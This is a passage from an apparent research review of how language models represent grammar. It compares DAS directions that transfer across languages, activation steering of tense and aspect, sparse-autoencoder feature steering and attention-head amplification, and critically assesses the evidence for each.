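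So DAS directions can still work on new verbs if the template stays the same. This makes the change of template a plausible cause of the poor transfer in Kumon and Yanaka's experiment, although the two studies used different models and constructions.

It is less certain what the direction represents. Many of the acceptable phrases begin with a verb that has no object, such as "looked down", so the direction could represent whether there is an object instead of the island. Based on a search of unrelated text, Boguraev and Mahowald propose that models represent "and" differently when it relates two events than when it only lists them. They offer this as a hypothesis to test in people.

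In a ranking of constructions, a low score can be the correct result for islands. If people reject a gap inside an island and the model gives it little probability, an intervention that supplies a filler should have little effect. A large effect would suggest that the intervention overrides the model's grammar.

### Other languages

Researchers can also apply a direction trained on English to another language, because a multilingual model processes all its languages in the same activation space. Boguraev and colleagues tested this with three constructions in 15 languages. Not every language has every contrast (Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number), so they tested number agreement in 12 languages, pronoun gender in 13 and object gaps in seven. For number agreement, the Italian counterpart of "The man/men near the cabinet" is "L'uomo/Gli uomini vicino alla tavola", and the next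 word is "è" ("is") for the singular or "sono" ("are") for the plural.

They trained one-dimensional DAS directions at each layer and sentence position in mGPT, Tiny Aya and the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, then applied each direction to the same construction in every other language. They used two main controls. The first was the familiar test with arbitrary next words, in this case each language's equivalents of "dog" and "give" or "run". The second applied a direction to a different construction, for example using a number direction on sentences that test pronoun gender.

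Transfer between languages exceeded both controls for all three constructions, in all four models and at every position. Sharing a language family helped less consistently. It significantly improved transfer for number agreement at the preposition in all four models and for pronoun gender at the name and verb in three models, but not for object gaps.

#### Typological distance

Grammatical similarity predicted transfer better than family did. The researchers measured the typological distance between two languages by comparing lists of their syntactic properties, such as word order. An increase in distance of one standard deviation lowered the score at every position in every construction:

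| Construction | Change in score at the three positions |
|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58, −0.56, −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46, −0.32, −0.50 |
| Object gap | −0.54, −0.78, −1.04 |

The largest of these changes, for object gaps at the verb, amounts to a 2.8-fold change in the odds. All nine are statistically significant.

However, languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and word pieces. The researchers found that all these measures of similarity correlate, and they had too little data to separate their effects. Shared word pieces can't be the whole explanation, since transfer exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts.

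The amount of training text seems to matter less across languages than across English constructions. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data, the languages with the most text were not consistently the best sources for transfer. The languages that transferred well in both directions were those most similar to the rest, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 based on only 7 to 13 languages.

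#### Model size

Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more mechanisms between languages, because they have less room for separate ones, but found no significant main effect of model size at any position. At three of the six positions in the two agreement tasks, typological distance mattered slightly more in larger models.

The absence of a main effect of size is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. There were only four models, the largest was about three times the size of the smallest, and they also differed in training data, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

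### New next words against new sentences

A direction found in English could also work in Italian because the model represents "men" and "uomini" similarly, even if the two languages share no mechanism for agreement. The researchers raise this possibility and give two arguments against it.

One piece of evidence is the effect of typological distance, which they would not expect if the direction only matched translations. But closely related languages share more vocabulary as well as more grammar, so matching words could produce the same effect.

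The other comes from a control inspired by Kumon and Yanaka, which keeps the openings but replaces the next words with grammatical alternatives that the direction was not trained on. For number agreement, "has/have" replaces "is/are". For object gaps, "a" and a comma replace "the" and a full stop. The control leaves out pronoun gender because "he" and "she" have no suitable alternatives across the languages.

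For number agreement, the directions transferred significantly more to the new words than to arbitrary words in every model and at every position. A direction that turns "is" into "are" also turns "has" into "have", as one would expect if it represented the subject's number.

The result for object gaps was much weaker. Transfer between languages was still greater than transfer to other constructions, but it exceeded the effect on arbitrary words in only four of twelve comparisons, three of them at the verb. Boguraev and colleagues point to the smaller number of languages, which does reduce the test's power because seven languages give only 42 ordered pairs, compared with 132 for number agreement. They also suggest that dividing the transfer scores by the large scores within each language lowered them. This explanation is less convincing because, if the control scores are divided in the same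 way, both sides of the comparison shrink and the test result should change little.

This control is less strict than Kumon and Yanaka's test because it keeps every word of the opening, so a direction tied to particular nouns or to one template could still pass. Kumon and Yanaka changed the opening as well, and they used DAS only on filler-gap constructions. The positive result for agreement therefore does not contradict their negative one. Both studies tested filler-gap constructions, and neither gives good evidence that DAS directions for these constructions are independent of the words they were trained on.

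Transfer between languages is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the translated sentences change every word but keep nearly the same template. The two studies also use different standards for success. Boguraev and colleagues ask whether an effect exceeds a control, while Kumon and Yanaka compare it with full replacement. A direction that kept a third of its effect could therefore pass the first test and appear to fail the second.

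Raw DAS scores make agreement look hard to change and most filler-gap dependencies look easy. If filler-gap scores depend more on the training words than agreement scores do, they would fall further on new sentences, and the difference between the two could narrow or even reverse. To test this, an experimenter would have to train DAS on both constructions, change the next words, the rest of the vocabulary and the template one at a time, and run full replacement on the same sentences. Neither study did this for agreement.

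## Steering grammar in whole sentences and generated text

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The experimenter usually needs no source sentence, and adds a fixed vector, such as one for "past tense", before letting the model write. An intervention that turns "is" into "are" only has to work for one word. In a longer text, each word the model produces becomes part of its input, so one change affects everything that follows. An intervention strong enough to change the verb can also change the topic or break the sentence.

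*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on English tense and aspect, which are not among CausalGym's 29 tasks. Tense places an event in the past, present or future. Aspect describes how the event unfolds: "she drives" is simple, "she is driving" progressive, "she has driven" perfect and "she has been driving" perfect progressive. The three tenses and four aspects combine to give 12 forms.

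### Finding and adding the directions

Klerings and colleagues collected 1,543 sentences, each with a single combination of tense and aspect. Some came from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o wrote others to add examples of rare forms. After balancing, they had 348 training sentences for each tense and 261 for each aspect. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each sentence, they summed the residual stream vectors of all tokens and divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

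They then used a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find a separate direction for each of the three tenses and four aspects. This variant computes the direction for "past" using only the average and spread of the past-tense sentences.

LDA barely outperformed random directions in CausalGym, where a swap along its direction may change the activation very little. In steering, the experimenter sets the size of the change:

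new activation = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is a direction of length 1 and α is the steering strength. This may be why LDA directions work better for steering, although the models and grammatical features also differ. Klerings and colleagues changed the activation in one layer, at the last token, each time the model generated another token.

### Tense against aspect

They used three tasks:

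1. **Random sentence.** The model receives one of 83 prompts such as "Output a random sentence".
2. **Repetition.** After two examples of a sentence and its copy, the model has to copy a third sentence.
3. **Temporal translation.** The examples change the tense or aspect, for instance from "I have been walking through the park" to "I have walked through the park". The model has to change a new sentence in the same way.

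To score an output, the researchers fed it back into the model without steering and classified its tense and aspect with linear probes. Efficacy is the share of outputs that have the target form and are not degenerate. An output is degenerate if it has no verb or repeats itself too much.

In the random-sentence task, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but for aspect it was only 66% and 51%. Tense and aspect were both harder to steer in the other two tasks, where efficacy ranged from 18% (aspect in both models) to 73% (tense in Qwen). These are best-case figures, because the researchers searched all layers and many strengths and reported the most effective combination for each task.

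Some successes in the random-sentence task need no steering, since a model asked for any sentence may produce the target form anyway. Every unsteered sentence with a single verb form has one of three tenses and one of four aspects, so without steering, the average success rate would be about 33% for tense and 25% for aspect if each target counted equally. This 8-point difference is much too small to explain why aspect scored 28 points lower than tense in Llama and 45 points lower in Qwen. In the other two tasks, the researchers excluded sentences that already had the target form.

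Klerings and colleagues attribute the lower scores in those two tasks to conflict between the task and the steering. For example, a model told to copy "I jumped into the lake" has to write "jumped", while steering towards the future favours "will jump". Klerings and colleagues don't explain why aspect is harder to steer than tense. One possibility is that aspect often needs several coordinated words. "Drove" expresses the past in one word, but the perfect progressive needs "has", "been" and "driving" in sequence, and the model could get any of them wrong. The future also needs an extra word, "will", so separate scores for each form would help to test this. But they report efficacy only for tense and aspect as a whole, so their results don't show whether forms such as the perfect progressive are harder than the simple aspect.

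### Strength and side effects

The right steering strength (α) depends on the model. Llama needed an α between 5 and 25, and Qwen between 100 and 250. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the length of the activation vectors, which is greater in Qwen and grows from layer to layer in both models. The same α has a smaller relative effect on a longer vector.

Aspect also needed stronger steering than tense in the random-sentence task. In Llama, the best settings were a strength of 5 in layer 13 for tense and 15 in layer 19 for aspect, although the later layer accounts for some of that increase. In Qwen, the best strengths were 100 for tense and 150 for aspect, in neighbouring layers.

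In Qwen, steering aspect also badly damaged the text. The researchers measured the relative change in perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In the random-sentence task, this change was 5.8 for tense and 240.3 for aspect, which they describe as a collapse in text quality. So even the 51% efficacy overstates how well the intervention worked, because the filter for degenerate outputs catches only missing verbs and repetition. In Llama, however, steering tense raised perplexity more than steering aspect did when the model had to repeat sentences (93.7 against 20.1).

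Steering can also change the content of a fluent sentence. Given the prompt "Output a random sentence", unsteered Llama wrote about the sun shining in the sky. That sentence was already in the present tense, but when the researchers steered Llama towards the present, it wrote about a 25-year-old student in the United States instead, so the "present" direction evidently changed more than tense. When they steered it towards the future, it wrote "I'm going to the store to buy some milk", which refers to the future but has a present progressive verb.

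The researchers measured this drift with BERTScore, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The average score between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for temporal translation. Content therefore changed least in the tasks where grammar was hardest to steer, probably because the examples in the prompt constrained both grammar and content.

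A further test was whether steering tense left aspect unchanged, and vice versa. The directions for the two properties are nearly perpendicular, yet on average fewer than half of all outputs both reached the target and kept the other property unchanged. Some of the remaining outputs failed this test because they missed the target, whether or not the other property changed.

The researchers also tried to remove the original tense or aspect while adding the new one. Subtracting the old direction at full strength lowered efficacy by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. If the activation has a value of 2 along "present" and the strength α is 15, full subtraction leaves −13, far below the 0 that would remove the present tense. Subtracting only the 2 that was there avoided most of the loss, but it brought no clear benefit over adding the new direction alone.

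### Where and for how long to steer

Klerings and colleagues examined the location of steering by hand, using two target tenses and three sentences for each of the two tasks with examples. In one case, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past:

| Where they added the "past" direction | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
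| Last token at every generation step | It was a day... |
| Generated "It", just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token, "is" | It is snowing. |

Steering at "It" works because the model uses the vector at that token to predict "is" or "was". Steering at "is" comes too late, as it can in the one-word tests, because the model is already predicting "snowing".

Steering for longer than necessary damages the generated text. Changing the last token at every step, as in the main experiments, produced "was" but did not preserve the rest of the sentence. The reported efficacy may therefore underestimate what steering briefly at the right word could achieve, although six sentences are too few to measure the gain.

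Steering the prompt worked only in the repetition task. Klerings and colleagues suggest that copying relies on a simple pattern, whereas temporal translation needs more complex grammatical reasoning. There is a simpler explanation for their published example, in which the model had to turn "It was snowing" into "It is snowing" and the steering target was again the past tense. The verb in the prompt was already in the past tense, so steering it toward the past should not change the answer.

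### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

An experimenter can use a sparse autoencoder to turn a feature up or down without fitting a direction to labelled sentences. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reports experiments of this kind on number, gender and tense. The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature in the middle layer to a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it.

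Changing a single feature often made a probe classify the translation differently, for example as past instead of present, but for some concepts it often failed. The interventions rarely affected other concepts. This does not show that they were more precise than those of Klerings and colleagues, who counted only successful outputs as selective, because an intervention that changed nothing would have had perfect selectivity by the measure used here.

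The researchers also tried the interventions on more natural sentences. Some interventions failed or produced degenerate text, and the researchers had to tune the feature values for each concept and language. Some features that strongly affected the probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so a feature can help identify a grammatical property without giving much control over it.

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed features in Llama-3.1-8B and asked GPT-4o whether the corresponding property had become more or less prominent in the output. They used GPT-4o because human evaluators could not easily see the effect of a single feature. In the table, "raised" means setting the feature to 10 and "removed" means setting it to 0. The controls are randomly chosen features from the same layer.

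| Property | Raised: success / control | Removed: success / control |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% |
| Politeness | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% |

Jing and colleagues say that raising features had a marked effect on every property they tested. That description is generous for past tense, where the difference between 12% and 4% is only four outputs with 50 trials. Jing and colleagues suggest that removing a feature has little effect because other features make up for it.

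The 12% for past tense can't be compared directly with the 94% efficacy for tense in the other Llama experiment, because the two figures measure different things. Klerings and colleagues fitted directions to labelled sentences, searched for the best layer and strength, and counted outputs in the target tense. Jing and colleagues set single features to a fixed value and counted outputs in which the past tense became more prominent.

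### Amplifying the filler-gap heads

Kumon and Yanaka steered Pythia-1B by multiplying the activations of attention heads instead of adding a direction. They applied a factor of 0.8, 1.5 or 2.0 to heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, which had stood out in their full-replacement experiments on filler-gap dependencies. They then tested the model on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

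BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so raising the probability of one word does not help if the probabilities of other words fall by as much. Kumon and Yanaka used only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens, because a difference in length can distort the comparison.

Multiplying the heads' activations by more than 1 raised accuracy on the filler-gap patterns or left it unchanged where it was already near maximum. In most patterns with room to improve, accuracy rose steadily as the factor went from 0.8 to 1.5. In the one exception, it was higher at 0.8 than with the heads unchanged. The gains extended to subject gaps, gaps in prepositional phrases and long-distance dependencies, although Kumon and Yanaka had identified the heads mainly from simple object gaps.

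Accuracy also rose for islands, NPIs, quantifiers and binding (what pronouns and reflexives can refer to). In subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with a distractor between subject and verb, in either a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. If the heads only recorded that a filler had occurred, amplifying them should not help a model match "author" with "is" in "the author near the senators is", which has no filler. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general.

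Islands are restrictions on filler-gap dependencies, so a gain on them does not require the three heads to have a more general role. The same applies to relative clauses, which also contain a gap. Gains on NPIs and on agreement across prepositional phrases are better evidence of such a role. The NPI gain is compatible with Kumon and Yanaka's earlier finding that NPI contexts share no common set of heads, since these three heads could supply structural information that the model combines with other signals in each context.

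A less specific explanation is also possible: amplifying almost any head that brings in distant words might help with sentences in which distant words matter. The obvious way to test this would be a comparison with other heads, but Kumon and Yanaka do not report one.

They found similar trends on SyntaxGym, except for subject gaps, for which they consider the test unsuitable. Each pattern has only 20 to 40 items, so one item changes a score by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

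They also amplified the corresponding heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and tested the model on HANS, a benchmark of inferences that depend on sentence structure. For example, "The judge near the actor slept" does not imply that the actor slept. Accuracy rose from 52.3% with the heads unchanged to 54.9% with them amplified by a factor of 1.5. The direction of the change fits the BLiMP results, but the model still scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

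### Which constructions researchers have steered

These experiments cover different parts of grammar in different depth:

| Widest test | Grammatical features |
|---|---|
| Steering generated text | Tense, aspect, number, gender, linking verbs |
| Amplifying heads and comparing whole sentences | Filler-gap dependencies, islands, NPIs, quantifiers, binding, agreement across distractors |
| Predicting the next word or a short region | Garden paths, subordination, pseudo-clefts |

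Only tense and aspect have directly comparable scores from open-ended prompts. The number and gender experiments used translation, where the source sentence fixes most of the content. Amplification experiments test whether a model gets better at recognising grammatical sentences, not whether a chosen feature can be changed.

Only number and gender agreement appear in both CausalGym's ranking and the steering experiments on generated text. None of the steering experiments tests whether an intervention can make a model write a sentence with a deeply embedded gap, the hardest construction for full replacement in Pythia-6.9B. Success would also be harder to define for such a gap than for tense. Almost any English sentence can be put in a different tense, but a gap needs a filler and a suitable clause, so the intervention would have to change the structure of the whole sentence.
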